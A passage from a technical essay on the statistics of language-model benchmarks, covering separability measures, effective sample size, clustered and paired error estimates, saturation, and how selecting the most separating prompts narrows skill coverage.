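(standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart).

They measured how well 15 benchmarks separate 11 open models, and they treat values above 0.4 as good separation and values below 0.2 as minimal. AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, scored 0.74, while MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, scored 0.16.

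The published scores of the 11 models are enough to compare this result with other measures. The last row of the table uses the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that still works when a model gets nothing right.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 19.4% | 71.5% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 11.3 points | 9.1 points |
| Standard deviation | 14.8 points | 11.9 points |
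| Discriminability score | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Pairs with separate 95% intervals | 24% | 65% |

The spread of scores is only about a quarter larger on AIME than on MATH-500, but the discriminability score is more than four times as high, because the formula divides by the mean score, which is low on AIME. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones leaves every gap between models unchanged, but MATH-500 then gets the higher discriminability score, 0.39 compared with 0.18 for AIME. A measure of separability shouldn't depend on whether right or wrong answers are counted.

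The 500 problems in MATH-500 also separate more pairs of models by confidence interval, 36 of 55 compared with 13 for AIME. One AIME problem counts for 3.3 points, so a single lucky answer can put two models more than 2 points apart.

Qian and colleagues report a bootstrap interval of 0.54 to 1.19 for AIME's discriminability score, and they attribute its width to the score's sensitivity to the set of models. The whole interval is above their threshold for good discriminability, but its upper end is more than twice its lower end. The interval for MATH-500 runs from 0.09 to 0.52, which spans minimal to good discriminability. Intervals this wide show that eleven models are too few to grade a benchmark this way.

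"Separability" also has an unrelated meaning. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, use it for a property of rating methods: if model A ranks above model B on each of two sets of prompts, A should also rank above B on the merged set. A method can have this property even on prompts that don't separate any models. The researchers split several benchmarks in half at random and checked whether the merged ranking kept the order of pairs that both halves ranked the same way. Elo kept 83% to 97% of those orders, depending on the benchmark, and Arena's Bradley-Terry method kept all of them. The average score always has this property when every model answers every prompt, because merging weights the two sets the same way for every model.

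### More prompts, or more varied ones?

*The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) applied Separability with Confidence to ToRR, a benchmark that tests how well models read tables. ToRR combines ten datasets, most with 100 questions each. The 14 models tested form 91 pairs. Single datasets separated between 38% and just over 71% of these pairs, and the whole benchmark separated 79%.

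They take this as evidence for using diverse datasets. But the full benchmark also has about ten times as many questions as each dataset, which alone would make the intervals roughly a third as wide. Comparing the full benchmark with a thousand questions from one dataset would show how much diversity contributes.

Diversity may even lower separability, because each resample of a varied dataset contains a different mix of questions, which makes the models' scores less stable. Two of the datasets, SciGen and NumericNLG, ask models to describe tables from scientific papers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues observe that the questions in each are much alike, so scores vary little between resamples and separability is higher.

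Stable scores on similar questions don't guarantee a stable ranking. ToRR presents every table in 35 versions, which differ in format, such as JSON or HTML, and in whether the rows are shuffled. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings from different selections of 11 versions had an agreement of 0.93 on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, but only 0.54 on NumericNLG. Resampling questions doesn't capture uncertainty from something all the questions share, such as their table format.

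### How copies inflate separability

Exact copies are the extreme case of similar questions. For a model that passes a share p of n prompts, the ordinary formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a benchmark contains four copies of every prompt, as in the earlier example of 300 questions repeated four times, n is four times as large and the formula gives half the standard error. The model's confidence interval is then half as wide, although the copies add no information. Ordinary bootstrapping also makes the interval too narrow, because it draws the four copies as though they were separate prompts.

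Halving the intervals of the four models from Arena-Hard gives GPT-4o mini a range of 73.7 to 75.9 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71.0 to 73.3. These ranges no longer overlap, so separability rises from 67% to 83%. Enough copies of the benchmark can separate any two models whose scores aren't exactly equal. About 1,450 copies would separate even Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are 0.1 points apart, and raise separability to 100%.

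Arena-Hard may have a mild form of this problem. GPT-4 Turbo judges each pair of answers twice, with their positions swapped, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgments per model. Li, Chiang and colleagues describe bootstrapping the comparisons. If they resampled the two judgments on a prompt separately, the intervals are somewhat too narrow. Separability rose from 80.5% with one judgment per prompt to 87.4% with two. Some of that increase could be an artifact, but some is probably real, since a second judgment reduces the judge's noise and any bias toward the answer shown first.

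### Effective sample size

Most redundant prompts are related but not identical, so each one adds some information. The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

Suppose n prompts come in groups of m, such as ten questions about each passage. Every result has variance v. Two results from the same group have correlation r, and results from different groups are uncorrelated. The sum of the results in one group then has variance

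m × v + m(m − 1) × r × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The first term comes from the m separate results and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of related ones. There are n/m groups, so the sum over the whole benchmark has variance n × v × (1 + (m − 1)r). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

v × (1 + (m − 1)r)/n.

With independent prompts the variance would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

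effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

The effective size is n when r is 0 and falls to n/m, the number of groups, when r is 1 and every group is a set of exact clones. For 1,000 prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the effective size is 1,000/3.7, or about 270. The standard error of a 50% score is then 3.0 points instead of the 1.6 that the ordinary formula gives.

Writing more questions about the same passages soon adds little. With 100 passages and a correlation of 0.3, the effective size cannot exceed 100/0.3, or 333, however many questions each passage has. Ten questions per passage give an effective size of 270. Another ten per passage would add only about 28, while ten questions on each of 100 new passages would add 270.

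A benchmark's effective size falls only slightly when few of its prompts have copies. MMLU's 106 pairs of exact clones reduce its 14,042 questions to an effective 13,833 if all the other questions are independent.

The correlation r includes the effect of shared difficulty. If the questions on one passage are all hard, a model that fails one is more likely than usual to fail the others, even if they test different facts. Q3, the measure of local dependence described earlier, removes the effect of difficulty first, so its values can't replace r in this formula.

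### Clustered standard errors

In practice, groups differ in size and in how closely their prompts are related. Clustered standard errors account for both without an estimate of r. The calculation subtracts the model's average score from its result on each prompt, adds up these differences within each group, and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of prompts.

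Suppose a model answers eight questions on four passages, two per passage. It passes both questions on two passages and fails both on the other two. Its average is 0.5, and the group totals of the deviations from that average are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 4, so the clustered standard error is √4/8, or 0.25. The ordinary formula gives 0.18. Four independent questions would also give 0.25, because the second question on each passage always had the same result as the first.

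Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, such as several questions about the same passage. A bootstrap can account for the same grouping by resampling whole groups instead of single prompts, which keeps all the questions about a passage together. Both methods need a reasonably large number of groups, because the error estimate is unreliable with only five or ten.

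In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of programming requests from 140 software projects. Each chain has 20 requests, and the agent has to build each one on the code it has already written. The benchmark grades 5,600 requests per run, but an early mistake can spoil later requests in the chain, so Cuadron and Gupta give its uncertainty as ±5.8 points, the margin for 280 independent results. Treating all 5,600 requests as independent would give ±1.3 points. For the agents' scores, they resample whole projects because chains from the same project may also be related.

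Clustering requires the evaluator to know which prompts belong together. This is easy when prompts share a passage or software project, but hard when they share a skill and no text. If the evaluator misses some groups, the intervals will still be too narrow. Clustering also leaves the scores unchanged, so a skill with too many prompts keeps its excess weight in the ranking.

### Paired comparisons

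Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare the models, even when each interval is correct. Suppose both scores have the same standard error s. Their 95% intervals separate only when the scores are at least 3.92s apart (1.96s on each side). But if the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √2 × s, so a gap of 2.77s is enough for 95% confidence. The overlap rule therefore requires about 99.4% confidence rather than 95%.

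It also ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. A resample with many hard prompts lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores across resamples, then

variance of the difference = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ × s_A × s_B.

If two models' scores have the same standard error s and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is also s, so a gap of 1.96s is enough to separate the models. The overlap rule requires twice that gap, and halving it by adding prompts would take four times as many.

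For example, suppose model A passes 620 of 1,000 independent prompts and model B passes 590. Their 95% intervals, 59.0% to 65.0% and 56.0% to 62.0%, overlap. The models have the same result on 890 prompts, and of the other 110, A alone passes 70 and B alone passes 40. Subtracting B's result from A's on each prompt gives an average difference of 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.04, so the 95% interval for A's lead is 1.0 to 5.0 points. Because this interval excludes zero, the paired comparison separates the two models even though the overlap rule doesn't.

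The results from the coding study show how much the choice of method matters. Each agent's score is the percentage of chains that it completes:

| Agent | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 61.3 to 71.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 56.2 to 66.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 46.7 to 59.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 45.8 to 57.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 45.4 to 57.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 45.1 to 57.0 |
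| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3 | 43.9 to 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2 | 39.0 to 51.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 38.5 to 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 33.3 to 45.3 |

The overlap rule separates 14 of the 45 pairs of agents (31%). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol are 11.3 points apart, but their intervals overlap by 0.3 points, so they count as a tie. Testing the difference between each pair's scores, still assuming independent errors, separates 22 pairs (49%). A paired test would probably separate more, because the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten agents and another 16% by none. If the agents' results were unrelated, fewer than one chain would be expected in each group.

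The 31% for this benchmark and the 87.4% for Arena-Hard aren't comparable, because a benchmark's separability, like a prompt's, depends on which models are tested. The 20 models in the Arena-Hard comparison included some much weaker than the leaders, such as Vicuna 33B, while the coding study tested ten fairly similar agents.

Even if all ten agents were equally good, paired tests at 95% confidence would separate about two of the 45 pairs by chance, so an evaluator who tests many pairs should require stronger evidence for each. Redundancy also affects paired tests. To account for it, the evaluator should calculate the difference between the two models on each prompt, then cluster those differences by group of related prompts. Shared difficulty mostly cancels out in the differences, so related prompts often reduce the precision of a comparison less than that of a single score.

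A statistically significant difference between models may still be too small to matter. On ToRR, where the overlap rule separated 79% of model pairs, significance tests that combined all ten datasets separated every pair. But nearly all the differences were less than half as large as their variation from question to question, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider relatively small. They suggest that such small differences were significant because there were so many results. Those results include 35 versions of each question, so treating the versions as independent would overstate the evidence.

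### Saturation

A benchmark loses separability as the best models approach a perfect score, a problem called saturation. Qian and colleagues suspect saturation on MATH-500, where their best model scored 87%.

Suppose one model makes half as many errors as another. If they score 80% and 60%, their intervals separate with 77 independent prompts, but if they score 99% and 98%, this takes about 2,200. Near 100%, the gap is so small that few benchmarks have enough prompts to confirm it. Errors in the answer key make the problem worse, since a 1% error rate in the key is as large as the difference between models scoring 99% and 98%.

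Very hard benchmarks have the same problem at the other end of the scale. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). At first, all the models scored within about 5 points of each other because they could solve almost none of the problems. No future model can beat the September score by more than 2.4 points. The benchmark could separate the leading models well only during the months in between.

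When the leading models all score too high on a benchmark for it to separate them, smaller and cheaper models may still have widely spread scores. Someone choosing among those models can keep using the benchmark.

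## Why selecting the most separating prompts narrows coverage

If an evaluator tries to make a benchmark separate models better by keeping only the prompts that separate them most, the remaining prompts tend to test the same thing.

### How correlated prompts increase spread

Suppose a benchmark has N prompts. Across the models, the results on each prompt have variance v, and the results on two different prompts have an average correlation of r. The models' total scores then have variance N × v + N(N − 1) × r × v. Dividing by N² gives

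variance of the average scores = v × (1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r).

The variance v of models' results on a right-or-wrong prompt is highest, at 0.25, when half the models pass. With v at 0.25 and 100 prompts, raising the average correlation r between prompts from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the standard deviation of the scores from about 0.17 to 0.32. Adding more prompts at r = 0.1 instead lowers the standard deviation toward about 0.16. Once about half the models pass each prompt, the only way to spread the scores further is to choose prompts whose results are more strongly correlated.

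Selecting prompts by discrimination, measured as item-total correlation, narrows coverage. The standard deviation of the models' average scores equals the average, over all prompts, of each prompt's standard deviation times its item-total correlation. Keeping the prompts with the highest item-total correlations therefore increases the spread, but it does so by favoring prompts whose scores correlate with one another. Selecting right-or-wrong prompts one at a time by separability need not narrow coverage, because a prompt that half the models pass has the same separability whatever skill it tests. It does narrow coverage if the models differ more in one skill than in others.

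Suppose a benchmark should cover five skills equally. Prompts on the same skill have a correlation of 0.4, and prompts on different skills have a correlation of 0.1. The last column below compares models' scores on each 100-prompt benchmark with the scores they would get on an unlimited number of prompts spread evenly over the five skills.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation with the full five-skill score |
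|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts on one skill | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 20 prompts on each of five skills | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The one-skill benchmark spreads the models over 50% more widely, but it is a much worse guide to what the evaluator wanted to know.

### The attenuation paradox

Psychometricians met this problem in the 1940s. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes Gulliksen's 1945 advice for maximizing a test's variance and reliability (the consistency of its scores). The items should be highly correlated and equally difficult, and about half the test-takers should pass each one. Gulliksen also saw that variance is greatest when half the test-takers score zero and the other half get everything right. Such a test can't distinguish between people within either half.

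Tucker explained in 1946 that if equally difficult items were perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all. On a benchmark of such prompts, if ten of 20 language models were above that difficulty and ten below, ten would score 1 and ten would score 0. The scores would have the highest possible standard deviation, 0.5, but the benchmark would order only 100 of the 190 pairs of models and leave the other 90 tied. If the prompts' difficulties were spread out so that every model got a different score, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.3, but the benchmark would order all 190 pairs.

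Loevinger named the paradox in 1954, calling reliability paradoxical because increasing it can lower a test's validity, which is how well the scores reflect what the test is meant to measure. This can happen even when every item tests the same ability, if the items cover too few levels of it. The one-skill benchmark above instead covers too few skills.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the usual correlation coefficient was the wrong measure of validity because the relationship is curved. With a better measure, the paradox remained but applied to a smaller range of cases, and Lord thought people greatly exaggerated how often it arose in real tests. Engelhard, in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, quotes Tucker's own practical advice that "it is safer for the reliabilities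 to be too high."

Few benchmark prompts are steep enough to produce the extreme case, but a milder version seems likely. Prompts that half the models in a mixed pool pass are most informative about models in the middle of the pool, while readers of a ranking often care most about the top models.

### Bandwidth and fidelity

In the 1950s, Cronbach and Gleser described a related trade-off in using tests to select staff, with terms borrowed from communication theory. In a fixed amount of testing time, an examiner can measure many things roughly (high bandwidth) or one thing precisely (high fidelity). If a model passes half of its prompts, an evaluator with 100 independent prompts can estimate one skill with a standard error of 5 points. Dividing the prompts equally among five skills raises the standard error for each to 11 points.

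Whether fidelity or bandwidth matters more depends on the decision. A company buying a model only to translate contracts needs fidelity, while a general ranking needs bandwidth. *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* discusses whether employers should assess applicants on narrow or broad traits, and observes that most practitioners and researchers seem to assume narrow measures are better. Slides from the Personality Project cite Humphreys's (1994) argument that short tests of similar items can't measure the breadth of intelligence.

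According to *Managing validity versus reliability trade-offs in scale-building decisions* (2020), when consistency and validity conflict, test builders usually favor consistency, even though validity is officially the higher priority. Benchmark builders are similarly tempted to favor separability over coverage, because they can calculate separability directly from the performance matrix but have to decide what the benchmark should cover before they can assess coverage.

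### A simulation of repeated selection

So far the models have stayed fixed while the evaluator chose the prompts, but in practice developers also respond to rankings. Liu and colleagues simulated both the evaluator's choices and the developers' responses, again describing each prompt by its skill shares and each model by its competence in each skill. The skills are independent, so improving one does not improve the others.

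The simulation starts with random prompts and models, then repeats two steps:

1. The program draws 64 random prompts and adds the one that separates the current models most.
2. A group of candidate models starts with no competence in any skill. The program gives them random improvements until one of them has the highest Elo rating of all, and adds that model to the pool.

In a second version, the program skips the first step and the prompts never change.

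Liu and colleagues tracked the variety of skills by calculating Shannon entropy for the average prompt and the average model at each step. Shannon entropy is the sum of each skill's share multiplied by the logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. With base-2 logarithms, four skills with equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy falls to 1.36 bits if one skill has 70% and the other three have 10% each, and to 0 if one skill has 100%.

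Over 32 trials, the models' entropy fell consistently under Elo even when the prompts stayed fixed, because new models improved mainly in the skills that the initial prompts happened to overrepresent. Adding the most separating prompts strengthened this trend, and the prompts' entropy fell too. In the run shown in detail, both the models and the new prompts concentrated on a single skill. Entropy stayed high when the paper's own game-based rating replaced Elo and separability.

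### Why models and prompts drift to one skill

Liu and colleagues explain the drift by asking which small change would improve a rating fastest. For a model, each skill counts in proportion to its share of the average prompt. Suppose the average prompt is 40% coding, 35% mathematics and 25% writing. One extra unit of competence in coding raises the model's advantage by 0.40, compared with 0.35 for mathematics and 0.25 for writing. Coding is therefore the best skill to improve, and with fixed prompts it remains so at every step, however small its original lead.

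A prompt separates models most when it tests only the skill in which their competences vary most. Suppose model A has a competence of 3 in coding and 1 in writing, and model B has 1 in coding and 2 in writing. A pure coding prompt separates them by 2 and a pure writing prompt by 1. A prompt that is half of each separates them by only 0.5, because B's lead in writing cancels part of A's lead in coding.

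The separability of a prompt that mixes skills can't exceed the weighted average of the separabilities of prompts that each test only one of those skills. So no prompt can separate the models better than one that tests only the skill in which they differ most. Selecting for separability therefore favors single-skill prompts over prompts that combine skills, such as a request to write code and explain it to a beginner.

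The two effects reinforce each other. Adding coding prompts makes coding count more toward the next model's ranking, so that model moves further ahead of the old ones in coding. The models then differ even more in coding, so the next coding prompt separates them better.

### What the simulation leaves out

Liu and colleagues used a simulation because nobody can repeat the development of language models with a different leaderboard, or separate the effect of ratings from other influences on developers in real data. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it affects real models.

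Several of the simulation's assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. Real developers have customers who want models for many purposes, so they don't maximize one rating. They also usually build on earlier models and methods, while each simulated model starts with no skills. A simulated model can also keep improving in one skill forever, and its lead on prompts that test that skill keeps growing. Real coding prompts eventually saturate, and an evaluator who selects for separability then has to choose other kinds of prompts.

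Keeping weak models in the pool delays this correction, because a coding prompt still separates them from the strong ones. The simulation never removes a model. Running it with a maximum score and retiring old models would show how much of the drift depends on these choices.

### How much one general factor explains

The assumption that skills are independent is the easiest to check against data, and it is clearly wrong, which weakens the case against narrow benchmarks. If the correlation between prompts on different skills in the five-skill example rises from 0.1 to 0.35, the one-skill benchmark's correlation with the full score rises from 0.63 to 0.94. The five-skill benchmark's standard deviation also rises to 0.30, close to that of the one-skill benchmark. When skills are this closely related, narrowing the benchmark does little harm but also adds little separation.

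Researchers measure the relationship by using factor analysis or principal component analysis to find a single quantity that explains as much as possible of the variation between models across many benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early results. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, whereas Ilić and Gignac later found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. Several newer studies also find one dominant factor, including *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025).

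| Study | Data | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onward, models with at least 8 scores | About 50% |

The percentages depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years produces high correlations. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer also reports that the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those from September 2024 onward, and interprets this as growing specialization. But the later group has only four models, so the estimate is very imprecise. Four models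 can yield at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are.

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between different categories. If the skills in the five-skill example had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, a one-skill benchmark would have a correlation of 0.86 with the full score, which is high enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

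A high rank correlation between two benchmarks is less reassuring when the models being compared are of similar strength. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 16 combinations of models and agent software on 54 benchmarks. They selected 12 of the benchmarks and concluded that the other 42 add little information, because each had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. But with 16 systems, a rank correlation of 0.7 means that a system's rank typically differs by three or four places between the two benchmarks.

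A general factor also explains less of the variation among leading models. Suppose it explains 75% of the variance in a wide pool. If the standard deviation of general ability is a third as large among the leaders, its variance is a ninth as large. If their particular strengths still vary as much as those of the wide pool, the general factor explains only 25% of the variance among them. A benchmark that covers one skill could therefore sort the whole pool well but rank the top five in an order that a broader benchmark would not support.

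Some differences between models lie outside the general factor. Epoch AI found a second, borderline significant component that was high for models that do well on computer-use tasks but worse on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that scores on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA were negatively related once the general factor was removed. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a visual pattern test, and the results correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

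### Would the correlations survive narrower tests?

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general factor. It may be "deep", meaning that one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all those tasks. Or it may be "contingent", meaning that the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI regards the second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since it matches the common impression that Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding.

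High correlations between skills under broad testing don't guarantee that a narrow benchmark would work equally well. If the general factor is deep, testing one skill is fairly safe even when developers try to maximize the score. If it is contingent, the correlations exist partly because different benchmarks and customers reward different skills. A ranking that tested only coding would give developers less reason to work on writing, and coding scores could then stop predicting writing scores.

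The evidence is also partly circular. When evaluators drop prompts with low item-total correlations, the remaining prompts agree more with one another, which makes a general factor look stronger. This can only raise the published percentages, though by how much is unknown.

### Diversity and stability

Broad coverage can also make a ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that the more the order of the models differs between tasks, the more easily small changes can alter the final ranking.

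They measure diversity by how much the tasks' rankings disagree. With n tasks and m models, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

diversity = 1 − 12S/(n²(m³ − m)).

The diversity is 0 when every task ranks the models in the same order and 1 when all the models have the same total. For example, if two tasks rank three models A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, then A, B and C have totals of 4, 5 and 9. S is then 14, and the diversity is 0.22.

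Sensitivity is the largest change in the ranking that an irrelevant change can cause. For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replace some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but should not change which model is better at it. They use a program to search for the amounts of noise that change the final ranking most. They report the share of model pairs that change order and the largest move by any model as a share of the full ranking.

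Other benchmarks rank models by how often they beat one another across tasks. Adding a model to such a benchmark can reorder the existing models, even though nothing about them has changed. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each over nine tasks. When a fourth model is added, model 2 beats it on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 moves ahead. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, implies that no method based only on rankings can rule out such effects and also meet a few other basic requirements.

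Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that changed order and at 0.77 with the largest move. Across the benchmarks based on wins, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs that change order | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (8 language tasks) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE (9 language tasks) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
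| Open LLM Leaderboard (6 varied tasks) | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

These are worst cases that a program searched for, so ordinary changes would usually have a smaller effect. The Open LLM Leaderboard figures also cover only its top 100 models, whose scores are likely to be close.

Adding random answers to a task is the same as reducing its weight. A task with 90% random answers counts a tenth as much, and the search could reduce a task's weight to 1% or less. For benchmarks that average scores, sensitivity measures how far an unfavorable choice of weights can rearrange the ranking. Some choices can change the ranking if the tasks disagree, but none can if they all agree. Much of the trade-off follows from this arithmetic, and it is not evidence that diverse benchmarks are less accurate.

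Similarly, Zhang and Hardt's most stable benchmark has no diversity. It consists of one task copied 100 times, so its ranking never changes. Using a narrow benchmark avoids arguments about weights only because every skill it omits gets a weight of zero.

### Prompts that separate no models

Selecting for separability also removes prompts that every model passes. These prompts don't affect the order of the current models, but some test behavior that every model should get right, such as refusing to help someone poison a water supply. Even if all current models refuse, an evaluator still needs the prompt in case the next model doesn't.

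Filtering by difficulty also narrows coverage. To build Harbor-Index, a compact benchmark for AI agents, Shi and colleagues kept only tasks that three leading models completed in at most a third of their attempts. This reduced 6,627 tasks to 1,311, and further checks cut these to 82. The filter suits a benchmark meant to be hard, but it excludes any safety requirement that those models reliably meet. In the same study, StrongReject, an easy test of whether models refuse harmful requests, was among the benchmarks whose rankings were hardest to predict from the others. Part of that independence could be noise if most systems scored near the maximum, but it suggests that difficulty is a poor guide to whether a test adds new information.

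Lord argued in 1954 that the basic question about a test is how well it distinguishes between test-takers for a particular decision, and calculated how difficult the items should be when the only aim is to divide people into passes and failures. For a safety requirement, the decision is whether a model is acceptable, so the best prompts are ones that a barely acceptable model would pass and a slightly worse one would fail, even if no current model is near that threshold.

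A test of whether a model's failure rate is low can need many prompts that don't separate the models. If a model passes 300 independent prompts without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1%. Passing 30 prompts would only show that the rate is below about 10%. An evaluator who discarded most of the 300 because every model passed them could no longer establish the 1% bound.

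Keeping these prompts in the average score isn't enough either. On a benchmark of 100 prompts, a model that fails the only safety prompt loses one point, which it can recover by solving one more algebra problem. Reporting the safety result separately, as a pass or a fail, prevents other scores from hiding the failure.

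## Selecting prompts for both separation and coverage

An evaluator who shortens a benchmark need not keep only the prompts that separate models most. Some selection methods use the text of the prompts, some use models' results on them, and some use both. Most published tests of these methods check whether the selected prompts produce the same ranking of models as the full set. Such tests provide little evidence about whether the selected prompts still cover the skills the benchmark should test.

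### Coverage and fidelity

Normalized entropy is a simple measure of coverage when prompts have category labels. It is the Shannon entropy of the category shares divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of categories. It is 1 when all categories have equal shares and 0 when one category has every prompt. The earlier example with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 0.68. A score near 1 can still occur when category sizes differ widely. MMLU-Pro scores 0.975 on its 14 categories, although mathematics has nearly four times as many prompts as computer science.

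Category labels are also coarse. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, measure coverage by concept instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one concept. For each concept, they add up how strongly it is active across a benchmark's prompts, then divide by the average for all concepts. A score of 1 means average coverage, and a score near 0 means the concept is missing.

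On ten common benchmarks, a few concepts had very high coverage and most had little. One of the ten most covered concepts was discussion of English Premier League football. About 1% of the concepts were missing from all ten benchmarks. These included regulatory compliance and explaining why an assistant needs more information.

A concept can be active because a prompt mentions it, even if the prompt doesn't test it. A missing concept may be irrelevant, since a model judge rated only 5% to 35% of the concepts relevant to any one benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues call the top tenth of concepts over-represented, so every benchmark has over-represented concepts by definition. Their list of concepts also contains near-duplicates, so the results depend on how the autoencoder divides topics, much as MMLU's weights depend on its list of subjects. The method seems most useful for finding specific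 gaps, such as MMLU's lack of any coverage of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Fidelity is how closely the ranking from a subset matches that from the full benchmark, usually measured by Spearman's rho. A subset that keeps the full benchmark's imbalance can have high fidelity but poor coverage.

### Selection by text

The method of Kjorvezir and colleagues, whose test of neighboring prompts came up earlier, needs no model results. It has four steps:

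1. The program computes an embedding for each prompt.
2. The program sets a cut-off distance at a chosen percentile of the distances between pairs of prompts.
3. It links every pair of prompts that are no farther apart than the cut-off.
4. A solver finds the largest set of prompts in which no two are linked. Mathematicians call this a maximum independent set.

Suppose prompt B is linked to A and C, but A and C are not linked to each other. The largest set is A and C, because keeping B would exclude both. The method therefore tends to keep prompts at the edges of a crowded topic and drop the typical ones in the middle.

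Kjorvezir and colleagues tried 2,558 combinations of solver, embedding model, distance measure, cut-off and benchmark, using the results of 66 models on four benchmarks. With cut-offs at the 10th and 20th percentiles, the method removed 64% to 82% of the prompts, and the average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.97 to 0.98. At the 95th percentile, only about 11 prompts remained and the correlation fell to 0.67.

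Even with a correlation of 0.98, the top models can differ. At the 10th percentile, the subset's top five models and the full benchmark's had an overlap of 0.68, measured as the number of models in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists that share four of their five models have an overlap of 0.67, so typically about one of the top five changed.

The most informative comparison is with random subsets of the same size. The table shows the recommended settings on the three benchmarks that have category labels.

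| | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept | 116 of 446 | 284 of 1,000 | 332 of 1,000 |
| Rank correlation, selected subset | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Rank correlation, random subsets | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Rank correlation, equal number per category | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| Normalized entropy, full benchmark | 0.942 | 0.975 | 0.778 |
| Normalized entropy, selected subset | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.810 |
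| Normalized entropy, random subsets | 0.936 | 0.969 | 0.775 |
| Random subsets less balanced than the selected one | 96% | 92% | over 99% |

On average, random subsets matched the full ranking slightly better than the selected subsets did. Across all the combinations, the typical selected subset had higher fidelity than only about 16% of random subsets of its size. The method's advantage is balance, which it achieves without seeing the labels.

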